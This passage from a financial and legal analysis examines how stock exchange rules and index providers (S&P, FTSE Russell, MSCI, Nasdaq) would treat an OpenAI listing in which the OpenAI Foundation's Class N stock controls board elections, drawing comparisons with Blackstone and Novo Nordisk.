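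The NYSE made exceptions in two 1996 rulings that let new investors elect a majority of the board at companies in financial distress. In one, the company's adviser had approached more than 95 possible investors and received a single proposal, for $45 million. The investor would get about 38% of the votes and the right to choose most of the directors for five years, as long as it kept at least 20% of the voting power. Two-thirds of the existing directors had to resign, which helped persuade the exchange that they were not protecting their own jobs. In the other ruling, the investor had promised to supply up to 64% of the equity capital and would have the right to elect four of seven directors for at most 12 years.

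In a 1995 ruling, the NYSE also approved a new class of stock that elected 80% of a subsidiary's directors. The parent needed this structure to distribute its stake to its own shareholders without owing more than $1 billion in tax. The new stock went to those shareholders, so nobody used it to take control of the board.

A Foundation that wanted its old right back would differ from all of these investors because it would be an existing shareholder with long-standing ties to the directors, and it would want permanent control without necessarily putting in any money. Its best chance would come in a financial crisis when only it had cash to offer. Even then, judging by the precedents, the new right would probably expire and depend on keeping a substantial stake, whereas the present Class N right has neither limit.

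The policy also limits how far OpenAI could strengthen the Foundation's position after listing. If its current shareholders agreed, OpenAI could go public under a charter that left out their right to remove directors. It probably couldn't take that right away after listing, because public holders would lose a vote that the Foundation kept. OpenAI could still sell new non-voting shares, which the exchanges allow because the buyers know the terms and nobody else loses a vote. This would let the company raise money without reducing the Foundation's share of the vote on removing directors.

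The exchanges would not prevent the Foundation from giving up its right, because public shareholders would gain votes and lose none. If the Foundation's board wanted to satisfy investors without taking an irreversible step, it could keep the Class N stock and consult them on appointments or choose directors they had suggested.

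## How index providers treat companies with unequal votes

Even if an exchange lists OpenAI, index providers decide separately whether index funds would have to buy its shares. In 2017 pension funds pressed index providers to exclude companies that gave public shareholders few or no votes. S&P banned new multi-class companies from its best-known indexes, then lifted the ban six years later. FTSE Russell set a minimum share of votes that the public must hold, and that rule still applies. MSCI considered two rules and adopted neither for its main indexes.

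Of these mainstream indexes' current rules, only FTSE Russell's minimum could exclude OpenAI because of its Class N stock. The outcome depends on which votes FTSE Russell counts.

### Snap's non-voting shares

Snap, the owner of the messaging app Snapchat, went public in March 2017 by selling only non-voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include large American public pension funds, asked the index providers to consult investors about such shares. It argued that index funds would otherwise have to buy them and that this would weaken the governance of public companies, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* (2023).

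The firms that run the largest index funds also disliked unequal votes, but they did not support the Council's remedy of excluding companies that had them. BlackRock called itself "a strong advocate for equal voting rights" but objected that exclusion would deprive its clients of possible returns. Vanguard and State Street had made similar statements, according to *The S&P and FTSE Russell should reverse course on dual class shares*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the exclusions. The pressure to exclude companies therefore came mainly from pension funds, not from the managers who would have to carry out an exclusion.

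### S&P's ban and its reversal

On 31 July 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices (2017) closed the S&P Composite 1500 to new companies with more than one class of share. The index combines the S&P 500, which covers large American companies, with one index of medium-sized companies and one of small companies. Existing members could stay, an exemption known as grandfathering. S&P left its broadest indexes, including its Total Market Index, open to new multi-class companies.

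S&P explained that the broad indexes represent everything investors can buy, so they "should not consider governance arrangements". The S&P 1500 was already more selective. At the time, a company needed positive earnings and at least 50% of its shares available for public trading. This explains why S&P felt free to add a condition to the S&P 1500, but not why it chose one about unequal votes.

The ban depended on how many classes of share a company had, not on how many votes each class carried. Bonnie, Golden and colleagues (2023) point out in *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility* that it therefore excluded some companies whose investors all had equal votes. Their example is the "Up-C", a structure in which the original owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company and hold a separate class of share for voting.

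The investment firm Blackstone was a less clear case, and closer to OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, controls a partnership whose preferred stock carries 39.7% of the votes. Blackstone did not technically have dual-class shares, but this arrangement had kept it out of the S&P 500, according to *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes*, an article in CIO, a magazine for institutional investors.

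S&P consulted again in late 2022, and on 17 April 2023 it made all multi-class companies eligible if they met the other conditions. The announcement by S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) refers only to changing markets, investor sentiment and the feedback it had received. S&P told CIO that so many companies, mainly in technology, had gone public with unequal votes that barring them "no longer served the index family's objective". It also said the ban was inconsistent, because it excluded newcomers while Alphabet, Meta and Berkshire Hathaway remained in the indices with similar structures.

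Amy Borrus, the Council's executive director, said it was "surprised and disappointed" and called S&P's reasoning "opaque". S&P's second reason is certainly a weak case for readmission, since S&P could also have ended the inconsistency by giving the older members a deadline to comply. The first reason is stronger, because an index meant to reflect the American stock market does so less well with every large company it leaves out. A ban therefore becomes harder to keep as more companies defy it.

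The old rule would have excluded OpenAI because it has more than one class of stock, but the current rule has no voting-rights test.

### FTSE Russell's 5% hurdle

FTSE Russell consulted its clients in June 2017, and 68% of respondents wanted companies to have a minimum share of their votes in public hands. Of those, 55% favoured a minimum of 25% and 23% favoured 5%, according to IR Impact's *Industry view*. FTSE Russell chose 5%, noting that most supporters of the 25% minimum used its British indexes, which already required a float of at least 25%.

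FTSE Russell's *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) requires a company from a developed market to have "greater than 5% of the company's voting rights" held by unrestricted shareholders, meaning those whose shares count as float. The hurdle covers the Russell indexes of American companies and FTSE's global and British indexes. Existing members had five years to comply, until September 2022, so FTSE Russell eventually applied its rule to both old and new companies, which S&P never did.

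The calculation divides the votes held by the public by the votes attached to all the company's shares, including shares that do not trade. In FTSE Russell's example, a company has 100 million listed shares with one vote each, and the public holds 65% of them. Insiders hold another 300 million unlisted shares with ten votes each. The public therefore has 65 million of 3.1 billion votes, or about 2.1%, and the company fails the test.

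FTSE Russell tests existing members every June and screens new listings quarterly. It also reviews the 5% figure and its definition every year and announces any change in March.

The text has no separate rule for a share that carries votes only on electing directors, but it has one for a kind of British share with extra votes on limited matters. FTSE Russell generally counts such a share as having one vote, and counts the extra votes only if it learns that a change of control has extended them to all matters.

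### MSCI's two proposals

MSCI, whose indexes are widely used by international investors, spent about 18 months considering how to treat companies with unequal votes. In June 2017 it proposed to exclude non-voting shares if the public held less than 25% of the company's votes. Most of the investors it consulted agreed, and many said they considered equal votes part of what makes a share common stock. A minority objected strongly, often arguing that regulators or exchanges should deal with the problem. In November MSCI (2017) widened the consultation to all companies with unequal votes and stopped adding such companies to some major indexes while it consulted.

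Its second proposal, in January 2018, was to keep these companies but reduce their weight. An index fund buys each company in proportion to its weight, which normally depends on the market value of its float. MSCI proposed to multiply that weight by the following ratio, up to a maximum of one:

*public's share of the votes ÷ public's share of the equity*

MSCI's *Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures* (2018) proposed multiplying a company's index weight by the ratio of its public shareholders' share of the votes to their share of the equity. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the public owned 88.2% of the equity but had 38.7% of the votes, a ratio of about 0.44, so index funds would have held less than half as much Alphabet stock. A company whose public shareholders had no votes would have been removed from the index. In MSCI's main global index, the ACWI, 12 of 2,493 constituents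 would have been removed and 204 would have had a lower weight.

MSCI noted that this method avoids an arbitrary threshold. It would also have given companies a reason to raise the public's share of votes, because even a small increase would have raised their index weight. Under FTSE Russell's hurdle, a company gains nothing by raising the public's share of votes from 6% to 40%.

BlackRock, a major MSCI client, opposed the plan. It said that regulators should set standards for voting rights and that the proposal could distort markets, according to Business Recorder's *MSCI indexes will not restrict stocks that deny shareholders a vote* (2018). On 30 October, MSCI (2018) announced that it would leave its main indexes unchanged. It reported "overwhelming support" for the principle of one share, one vote, but deep division over whether indexes should enforce it. MSCI argued that an index of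 the investable market should include any share that most investors can buy, including shares without votes. Even Snap was eligible, and additions would resume in early 2019, according to MSCI's *Results of the Unequal Voting Structures Consultation* (2018).

MSCI instead used the weighting method for a separate, optional family, the Voting Rights-Adjusted Indexes. At the end of 2025, the adjusted version of the ACWI had 2,500 constituents and the ordinary version had 2,517, according to MSCI (2025). Their returns have differed very little. An investor who objects to unequal votes can therefore switch without taking much financial risk, but the switch puts little pressure on most companies.

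For its adjusted indexes, MSCI (2023) counts a share class's votes as zero if the class cannot elect any directors, even if its holders can vote on everything else. A class that alone elects some of the directors, but has no vote on the others, also counts as zero if the fraction of directors it elects is smaller than both its share of the votes and its share of the equity. The 2018 proposal was more lenient about such partial rights and would have ignored them at Nike, for example, where the Class B shares elect a quarter of the directors.

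### New rules for very large listings

By early 2026, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public at very high valuations. Index providers normally make a newly listed company wait through a "seasoning" period before adding it, so that the market has time to settle on a price. A long wait for companies this large would leave a noticeable gap in the index.

Nasdaq (2026), which runs the Nasdaq-100 index as well as the exchange, approved changes to the index's rules in March that took effect on 1 May. Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market* explains that a newly listed company can now join after 15 trading days if its full market value ranks it among the 40 largest members. Nasdaq also abolished its 10% minimum float.

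The index appears to have no voting test. Its members include Alphabet's non-voting shares, and a company that enters quickly must meet all the usual conditions except seasoning.

Some investors told Nasdaq that fast entry could steer index funds' money into "unproven or overvalued securities", according to its summary of responses (Nasdaq, 2026). The SEC's *Letter Type C*, a form letter of objection from members of the public, focuses on the weighting. Nasdaq can give a company with a small float up to three times the weight its float would justify, so index funds may have to compete for relatively few shares.

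S&P considered similar exceptions. In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed shortening the seasoning period for the S&P 1500 from 12 months to six. It also proposed waiving the profit requirement and the current 10% minimum float for any company at least as large as the 100th-largest in its Total Market Index. That company was worth about $112 billion at the end of 2025.

On 4 June S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three changes for the S&P 1500, including the S&P 500. It said companies should not receive exceptions "solely based on market capitalization", though it acknowledged that strict rules might make the indexes less representative. The same concern helped end the ban on multi-class companies in 2023. So far, strict rules seem to have made the S&P 500 only slightly less representative. By S&P's own figures, no more than two companies above the proposed size threshold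 were missing from the index at the end of any year from 2013 to 2025.

S&P relaxed the entry rules for its broad indexes. A company with a float below 10% can now enter the Total Market Index if the value of that float meets a threshold, which is about $11 billion based on end-2025 figures. Large new listings can join five business days after S&P announces that they qualify.

FTSE Russell also reopened the question of votes in its *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026), which suggested that the largest companies might need only some of their votes in public hands, instead of more than 5%. The proposal got too little support. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) reports that opponents wanted the same rule for companies of every size, and that some saw voting rights as an attraction of the Russell indexes. In May FTSE Russell kept the 5%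 requirement but agreed to add very large listings after five trading days.

FTSE Russell made one concession on both votes and float. Early investors and employees usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing (a lock-up), and FTSE Russell does not count their shares as float until the lock-up ends. A large new company can now join with less than 5% of its votes in public hands if the end of lock-ups will bring it above that minimum within 12 months. The same applies to the FTSE global indexes.

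MSCI already had a procedure for adding some new listings early. According to State Street's *Mega cap IPOs implications for institutional investors and index managers*, the S&P 500 still has the strictest entry conditions.

### What the rules would mean for OpenAI

The table assumes that OpenAI lists at its June 2026 value of $852 billion, with 15% of its ordinary shares in public hands. The 15% figure is invented, and a first sale might well be smaller.

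| Index | Could the Class N stock keep OpenAI out? | Earliest entry | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | No | 12 months after listing | Profit in the latest quarter and over the last four combined; selection by S&P's committee |
| S&P Total Market Index | No | Five business days after S&P's announcement | Minimum float, by percentage or value |
| Russell US and FTSE global indexes | Depends on how FTSE Russell counts votes | After five trading days | Float above 5%, immediately or within 12 months |
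| MSCI's main indexes | No | Early inclusion possible | Size and float |
| MSCI Voting Rights-Adjusted Indexes | Yes | None under the present structure | Not applicable |
| Nasdaq-100 | Apparently not | After 15 trading days | Listing on Nasdaq, not the NYSE |

OpenAI's lack of profit is a more serious obstacle to joining the S&P 500 than the Foundation's powers. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it cannot enter the index before the first half of 2028. It lost billions of dollars in 2025, and it would stay out for as long as the losses continued. Even a profitable OpenAI would not be guaranteed a place, because the committee chooses among eligible companies and considers the balance between industries. Based on S&P's March 2026 figures, a 15% float would give OpenAI a weight of about 0.23%.

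MSCI's adjusted indexes would exclude OpenAI because its ordinary shares cannot elect any directors. The shares' power to remove directors would not change this, because MSCI's condition concerns only elections.

FTSE Russell's hurdle is the difficult case. Suppose OpenAI has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, the public holds 15 of them, and the Class N stock votes only on directors.

| Votes counted | Held by the public | Total | Public's share | Result |
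|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ordinary resolutions | 15 | 100 | 15% | Passes |
| In board elections | 0 | All held by the Foundation | 0% | Fails |

The wording favours the first count, because FTSE Russell adds up the votes that shares confer regardless of what the votes are about. A single Class N share with one vote would hardly change the total. FTSE Russell's treatment of British shares also supports the first count, because it normally disregards extra power that applies only to certain matters.

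The purpose of the hurdle supports the second. FTSE Russell introduced the hurdle to protect "the shareholder's voice", and the vote on directors is usually shareholders' most important vote. The comparison with British shares is also imperfect, because their holders have extra votes only in limited circumstances, whereas the Foundation decides every board election.

FTSE Russell would probably use the first count, because the second depends on a condition that MSCI wrote into its text and FTSE Russell did not. In its February consultation, FTSE Russell estimated OpenAI's weight in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, at 0.09%. But it warned against assuming that the company was eligible, so the estimate is not a ruling on the Class N stock.

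OpenAI's listing charter, which is still unpublished, could change the result under the first count. With a 15% float, the company would pass only if the shares not held by the public averaged fewer than about 3.4 votes each. If they had ten votes each, the public would hold 1.7% of the votes.

Under the second count, the allowance for lock-ups would not help, because the public would still have no votes for directors after the lock-ups ended. But OpenAI could pass without taking control away from the Foundation by giving the Class N stock 65% of the votes in board elections and the ordinary shares 35%. The public, with 15% of the ordinary shares, would then have 5.25% of the total vote, and the Foundation could still fill every seat. This change would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, so the Foundation would have to consent and notify California's attorney general.

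The money at stake in the Russell indexes is modest. FTSE Russell assumed in February that OpenAI would sell $60 billion of stock at a company valuation of $1 trillion. Funds tracking its indexes of large American companies held about $2.3 trillion, so at a weight of 0.09% they would buy roughly $2.1 billion of OpenAI stock, or 3.5% of the offering. This estimate excludes funds that track the FTSE global indexes. OpenAI would have some reason to adjust its charter to qualify, but little reason to give up the Foundation's control.

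## What exclusion from the S&P 500 changed

S&P's ban on new multi-class companies, which ran from July 2017 to April 2023, would not affect OpenAI today. But S&P could bring it back, and investors who dislike the Foundation's Class N stock could press other index providers to copy it. Researchers can use the ban to study how much the threat of exclusion influences companies. It is a natural experiment, a real-world change they can study somewhat as if they had arranged it. Founders' behavior suggests that the threat has little influence on people who are about to list a company they control. It may have had more effect on companies that had been listed for years.

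### New listings before, during and after

In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts the American operating companies that went public each year with more than one class of share. S&P's ban also depended on the number of share classes.

| Year | S&P's ban | New listings | With more than one class | Share of all listings | Share of technology listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No | 158 | 28 | 18% | 11% |
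| 2014 | No | 206 | 21 | 10% | 6% |
| 2015 | No | 118 | 22 | 19% | 37% |
| 2016 | No | 75 | 9 | 12% | 24% |
| 2017 | From 31 July | 106 | 30 | 28% | 43% |
| 2018 | Yes | 134 | 27 | 20% | 36% |
| 2019 | Yes | 113 | 26 | 23% | 35% |
| 2020 | Yes | 165 | 33 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | Yes | 311 | 103 | 33% | 46% |
| 2022 | Yes | 38 | 8 | 21% | 50% |
| 2023 | Until 17 April | 54 | 14 | 26% | 44% |
| 2024 | No | 72 | 16 | 22% | 43% |
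| 2025 | No | 90 | 37 | 41% | 48% |

The proportion of new listings with more than one class of shares rose from 14% in the four years before the ban to 26% in the five full years it was in force.

This doesn't prove that the ban had no effect, because the share might have risen further without it. The ban also covered all new listings from the same day, which leaves no obvious comparison group of American companies. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) dates the start of the rise to around 2010–12, and technology companies pulled away from the rest in about 2015. Whatever caused the trend therefore began well before S&P acted.

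One possible explanation for the trend is that private capital became easier to raise, so founders needed public investors less and could set their own terms. Adams and Ferreira also cite the legal scholars Libson and Hannes, who suggest that institutional investors and their governance advisers partly contributed to the trend by persuading established companies to dismantle older takeover defences. Founders then turned to unequal votes, which go into the charter before a listing and which nobody can remove without the founder's consent.

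The share depends heavily on which companies one counts. Adams and Ferreira, who leave out Up-Cs and several kinds of investment vehicle, put the peak at just under 40% in 2020 and 2021, compared with Ritter's 20% and 33%. Both counts rise over the period as a whole.

The ban looks even weaker when measured by value. According to Adams and Ferreira, companies with unequal votes made up nearly 60% of the market value of new listings at the 2020–21 peak. Among technology companies, the figure was close to 95% from 2020 to 2022. A few giant listings dominate these totals, but they are the relevant ones because only large companies have a realistic prospect of joining the S&P 500. The founders whose companies stood to lose the most investment from index funds were also the most willing to give it up. Brian Chesky, for example, kept Airbnb's dual-class structure when the company listed in 2020.

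The share of newly listed companies with more than one class of stock fell from 28% in 2017 to 20% in 2018, which may reflect a small early effect of the exclusion. At the 2017 rate, about 38 of the 134 companies that listed in 2018 would have had more than one class, instead of 27. A difference of eleven companies could easily be chance, though, and the 2017 share was unusually high.

Ending the ban had no immediate effect. In 2024, the first full year without it, the share was 22%, about the same as from 2018 to 2020. In 2025 it rose to 41%, the highest in Ritter's records, which go back to 1980. Since a listing takes a long time to prepare, the rise could be a delayed response to the end of the ban. But most of the rise came from companies outside technology, where the share went from 17% to 37%, and it isn't obvious why the ban would have deterred their founders more than others.

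### Why founders could afford to ignore it

In 2017 some critics of the ban expected it to affect companies too strongly. The R Street Institute commentary warned that highly valued private companies would have less reason to list. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a law and finance site, warned that "too many entrepreneurs may give up their control". It also suggested that founders might instead keep control and forgo index membership, and that investors in index funds would then complain about missing fast-growing companies. This was closer to what happened, since S&P eventually cited the number of missing companies as a reason for admitting them.

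Hirst and Kastiel (2019), in *Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion*, expected a weaker response. They compared listings before and after the new rules and concluded that the effect was limited but not zero, with a few insiders at the margin choosing equal votes. They give several reasons why a founder would discount the threat:

- The effect of index membership on the share price may be small to begin with.
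- Membership comes some time after the listing, and money later is worth less than money now.
- S&P chooses among eligible companies, so a founder who gives up control may still not get in.
- The founder can list with unequal votes, wait until the company would otherwise qualify, and only then decide whether to drop them. Hirst and Kastiel call this a "free option".

Once a company is public, all its shareholders bear the cost of exclusion, but only the insiders have control. A founder who owns 10% of the stock bears a tenth of the loss from any fall in the share price and keeps all of the control. The OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the stock, would bear more of the cost than many founders do. But it would also have good reason to wait before surrendering any special right, because the exchanges' rules would make that right very hard to get back.

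Counting new dual-class listings is only a partial test of whether exclusion changed founders' behavior. Some founders might list with unequal votes and drop them years later, or adopt a sunset clause that ends them automatically. Hirst and Kastiel noted that a small but growing proportion of dual-class companies were choosing sunset clauses tied to a date.

Sunset clauses became more common both among companies that the ban affected and among those it did not. Outside the S&P 1500, the proportion of companies with unequal votes that had a sunset clause rose from 30.9% in 2015 to 68.1% in 2022, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Dual Class Share Structures* (2022). In the S&P 500 it rose from 22.2% to 47.1% by 2021, before falling back. Those companies were already in the index and could stay there with their structures unchanged, so they did not need a sunset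 clause. More general pressure from investors would explain both increases. Many of the clauses were also not very demanding, because they depended on an event that might never happen or took effect more than seven years after the listing.

The clearest change was in the sale of non-voting shares. Hirst and Kastiel found in 2019 that no company had sold them in its initial public offering since Snap. They count this as at least a symbolic win for investors, who had feared that Snap would set a precedent. FTSE Russell's 5% hurdle probably contributed as much as S&P's ban, because it gave founders a reason to sell low-vote shares instead of non-voting ones, whereas the ban treated both alike.

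### What index funds' money is worth

Supporters of the ban argued that a company excluded from an index loses index funds as buyers, which lowers its share price and means it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. This would give a founder who cares about the price a reason to accept equal voting rights. Sceptics reply that other investors will buy the shares at almost the same price.

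Andrew Winden and Andrew Baker used an event study to test how the shares of multi-class companies responded to S&P's announcement of July 2017. An event study measures abnormal returns, which are the differences between how shares moved around an announcement and how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. Winden (2024) reports in *Regulation by Indexation?* that none of the abnormal returns for the companies S&P shut out was statistically significant. He and Baker inferred that exclusion would not noticeably raise a company's cost of capital.

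That is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. S&P had been consulting publicly since April, so prices may already have reflected some of the risk. Many of the companies were probably too small or unprofitable to expect a place in the index soon, so the effect of exclusion would be hard to detect even if it mattered a great deal to a future company like Airbnb.

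Studies of companies that do join the index are consistent with this. Greenwood and Sammon (2022), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that joining the S&P 500 brought an average abnormal return of 7.6% in the 1990s but only 0.8% in the 2010s. Companies that left the index in the 2010s lost only 0.6%. Meanwhile, index funds' share of the American stock market grew from 8% at the end of 2012 to 18% ten years later, according to industry figures that Winden cites.

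The jump in a company's share price when it joins the S&P 500 hasn't grown with the amount of index money, and Greenwood and Sammon offer several reasons why. More companies now reach the S&P 500 from S&P's mid-cap index, so funds that track the mid-cap index sell as the S&P 500 funds buy. Traders have become better at supplying shares when an index changes, and they may also be better at guessing which company will join next. Much of the new index money may also have come out of actively managed funds that already held similar shares.

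The average combines two groups with different results, and the difference matters for a company like OpenAI. In the 2010s, companies that joined the S&P 500 from outside S&P's other indexes still gained 5.4%, while those that moved up from the mid-cap index lost 1.8%. Vijh and Wang (2022) also found that promotion from the mid-cap index now tends to lower a company's share price, while demotion to it tends to raise the price. They concluded that mid-cap membership has become relatively more valuable. S&P's ban also covered the mid-cap index, so exclusion from that index may have hurt a medium-sized company more than exclusion from the S&P 500.

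OpenAI can show the scale of the buying at stake. Since index funds buy in proportion to float:

*index funds' purchases ÷ company's market value = index funds' share of the market × float*

Suppose again that OpenAI is worth $852 billion and that 15% of its ordinary shares are in public hands. If index funds own 18% of the market, they would buy 2.7% of the company, or $23 billion of stock. Winden also cites Chinco and Sammon's broader estimate of 33.5%, which includes institutions that follow an index without using an index fund. At that share, the purchases would be 5% of the company, or $43 billion. Both figures are upper limits on the purchases that a ban by S&P alone would prevent, because funds that track other providers' indexes would still buy.

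These sums are large, but their importance to the Foundation depends on how far they would move the share price. A 0.8% gain would add about $1.6 billion to its stake of nearly $200 billion, and a 5.4% gain would add about $10.8 billion. But the Foundation would collect the gain only on shares it sold before the price fell back. A 2017 study by Patel and Welch, summarised by Winden, found that the price rise on joining the S&P 500 had always been temporary, and the Foundation would have to give up control permanently to get it.

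These averages come from companies far smaller than OpenAI, and the effect could differ for a very large company with a small float. But it would have to be many times larger to seem worth giving up control of the whole company.

### Where index rules have had more force

A rule change in Germany put more pressure on controlling shareholders. From June 2002, the exchange operator Deutsche Börse chose index members by the market value of the tradable shares in their more liquid class, instead of the company's total market value. *Loss of Voting Power*, by Betzer, van den Bongard and Goergen, uses the change to study why companies abolish dual-class shares, since a company with two classes now had to choose between keeping both and having a larger weight in the index. The software company SAP merged its classes in 2001, a year before the rule took effect, and said it wanted to keep its index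 weight.

The German rule applied to companies that were already in an index and knew what they could lose. S&P exempted its existing members, so its ban affected founders whose companies had never been in the index and might never be invited to join. A future rule without that exemption would threaten OpenAI more if it had already joined the index.

Index providers have more power over some governments than over American founders. In 2015 Peru's finance minister travelled to New York to persuade MSCI not to move the country out of its emerging markets index, and succeeded after describing planned market reforms. Winden argues that an index provider has real power only where it controls access to money that isn't available elsewhere. Foreign investors may avoid a small country's whole market if the country drops out of the index, but an American company that loses index funds can still sell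 shares to nearly all other investors.

That argument weakens as index funds grow. Winden accepts that exclusion could become more costly if index funds held so much of the market that too few other buyers remained. But he cites an estimate that prices could stay efficient even if passive investors held 60% to 70% of the market.

### Four private equity managers

Private equity managers raise money from investors and use it to buy whole companies. When the ban began, insiders chose the boards of four large managers, Apollo, Carlyle, KKR and Blackstone, and public shareholders had little or no say. All four were already listed, so they faced the choice between keeping insider control and becoming eligible for the index, which Hirst and Kastiel's free option leaves until later.

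The private equity firms Carlyle, Apollo and KKR all decided during the ban to move to one share, one vote. Carlyle made the change at the start of 2020, and Apollo in January 2022, when it merged with the insurer Athene. KKR announced in October 2021 that it would end its special control share by 31 December 2026. The timing is consistent with a response to the ban, but KKR announced at the same time that its founders were handing over to new chief executives, which raised the question of who should control the firm after the founders.

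Giving up special control rights did not guarantee a place in the S&P 500, and it turned out not to be necessary. Carlyle gave up its special control rights but was still outside the index more than three years later, when the ban ended. KKR joined in June 2024 with its control share still in place, and Apollo joined that December.

Blackstone waited for the ban to end and let its insiders keep the power to choose its board. By spring 2023 it was worth about $100 billion, and its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, told investors that it was the largest company outside the index, according to CIO. Analysts expected its share price to rise once index funds had to buy it. S&P first gave a vacant place to Axon, a manufacturer worth $16 billion, but Blackstone and Airbnb joined in September 2023.

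### How close Blackstone is to OpenAI

Blackstone's *Earnings Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*, a note to its 2025 accounts, describes two special classes of stock, each with a single share. The holder of the Series II share elects all the directors, while the holder of the Series I share votes with the common stockholders on other important matters. Neither share entitles its holder to dividends or any of the company's assets.

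| | Blackstone | OpenAI under its present charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Blackstone Group Management L.L.C., through the single Series II share | The Foundation, through Class N stock |
| Can ordinary shareholders elect directors? | No | No |
| Can they vote on a merger? | Yes, together with the Series I share | Generally yes, under Delaware law |
| What they can do about the people in control | Vote, with the Series I share, to remove the Series II holder and name a successor | Remove up to a third of the directors in a year, by a two-thirds vote |
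| Who can end the special holder's power | Shareholders, by that vote | The Foundation's board, by giving up the stock |

Blackstone and OpenAI both separate the vote on directors from most other votes, so Blackstone is a much closer precedent for OpenAI than an ordinary dual-class company such as Airbnb. On paper, Blackstone's public shareholders also have a stronger remedy than OpenAI's, because they can replace the holder that chooses the board, not just some of the directors.

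The remedy is hard to use in practice. Schwarzman's partnership had 39.7% of the votes in 2023, so even if a simple majority of all votes could remove the Series II holder, shareholders with about 83% of the remaining votes would have to support the removal.

Blackstone's insiders have also had more freedom to amend its charter. Under a 2019 Blackstone filing, the board and the holder of what was then its Class C stock could together make several kinds of amendment without other shareholders' approval. The board had to decide that the change would not materially harm the other shareholders as a whole, or that it was needed to satisfy a regulator or to help the stock trade on an exchange. OpenAI's board and the Foundation would normally need a shareholder vote to amend OpenAI's charter.

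Blackstone's entry into the S&P 500 does not show how FTSE Russell would treat OpenAI. According to 2023 figures, shareholders outside Schwarzman's partnership had about 60% of Blackstone's votes on ordinary matters and none in board elections, so it is unclear for Blackstone, as for OpenAI, which votes count towards FTSE Russell's voting hurdle.

S&P, at least, has not treated a special share that elects the whole board as a barrier since the ban ended. Investors who choose their own shares may find Blackstone's version easier to accept than OpenAI's, because Blackstone's chief executive has an obvious interest in its profits, while the Foundation's directors must put a public mission first, even when that costs shareholders money.

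## Listed companies whose boards answer to a foundation, trust or partnership

Some listed companies answer to bodies with a duty beyond the share price, unlike Blackstone, where insiders who expect to profit from the company choose the board. A foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, a school's trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey, and a group of trustees guards the independence of the news agency Reuters. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba answers to a partnership of its own managers, which has no charitable purpose. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the partnership has a right to fill board seats that does not depend on how many shares it owns.

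Each of the four bodies has faced a serious challenge and kept its rights. The reasons differ, and only some apply to OpenAI.

### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk has two classes of share. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York, while the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes each, are not traded. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns every A share and some B shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings. According to Novo Nordisk, these holdings made up 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes in November 2024. The foundation's purposes are to give the group's companies a stable base and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

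Other shareholders cannot vote to remove the foundation's majority. Changing the company's articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, and the foundation alone has more than two-thirds of the votes. Issuing new B shares would dilute its voting power only slowly, because the A shares would keep a majority of the votes until they fell from 24% of the capital to about 9%.

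The foundation's board also cannot simply give up control. The foundation's articles, which a state regulator, the Danish Foundation Authority, has approved, forbid it to sell the A shares, and ending the difference in votes would breach them too. The OpenAI Foundation has more freedom because its board can decide to surrender the Class N stock.

Novo's foundation used its majority in 2025. The company had launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021 but then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and in August it replaced its chief executive. The board wanted to add a few new directors and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would not stand for election again, which left one director from Novo Holdings and four elected by employees. Lund said the board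 had called the election in view of the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" (Novo Nordisk (2025)).

The foundation nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. He said the old board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market, which he called "a huge failure" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The foundation gave similar reasons in milder terms, saying that the new chief executive needed directors with different skills and that waiting for the annual meeting in March would take too long (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

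The Novo dispute was therefore about how to run the business. The foundation did not ask the company to earn less for the sake of science or charity. Investors worry that the OpenAI Foundation might make a similar request, but this dispute is weak evidence of how they would react.

Investors objected mainly to the concentration of power. No one had ever chaired both the foundation and the company (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025). The governance adviser ISS recommended abstaining, citing "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders" (Asianet Newsable). The California teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, planned to vote against the changes, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained on all five proposals (Mint, *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup*, 2025). But a portfolio manager at the German firm Union Investment supported the new board, while warning it against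 risky deals.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation would have won the board vote by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had voted against it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was the company's third-largest shareholder, with 1.79% of the shares (The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025)), but it had only about 0.6% of the votes because it held B shares. The meeting elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement.

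The share price fell 2.4% on the day of the announcement. The shares had already lost more than half their value over the previous year, so the dispute over control cost shareholders little compared with the company's commercial troubles.

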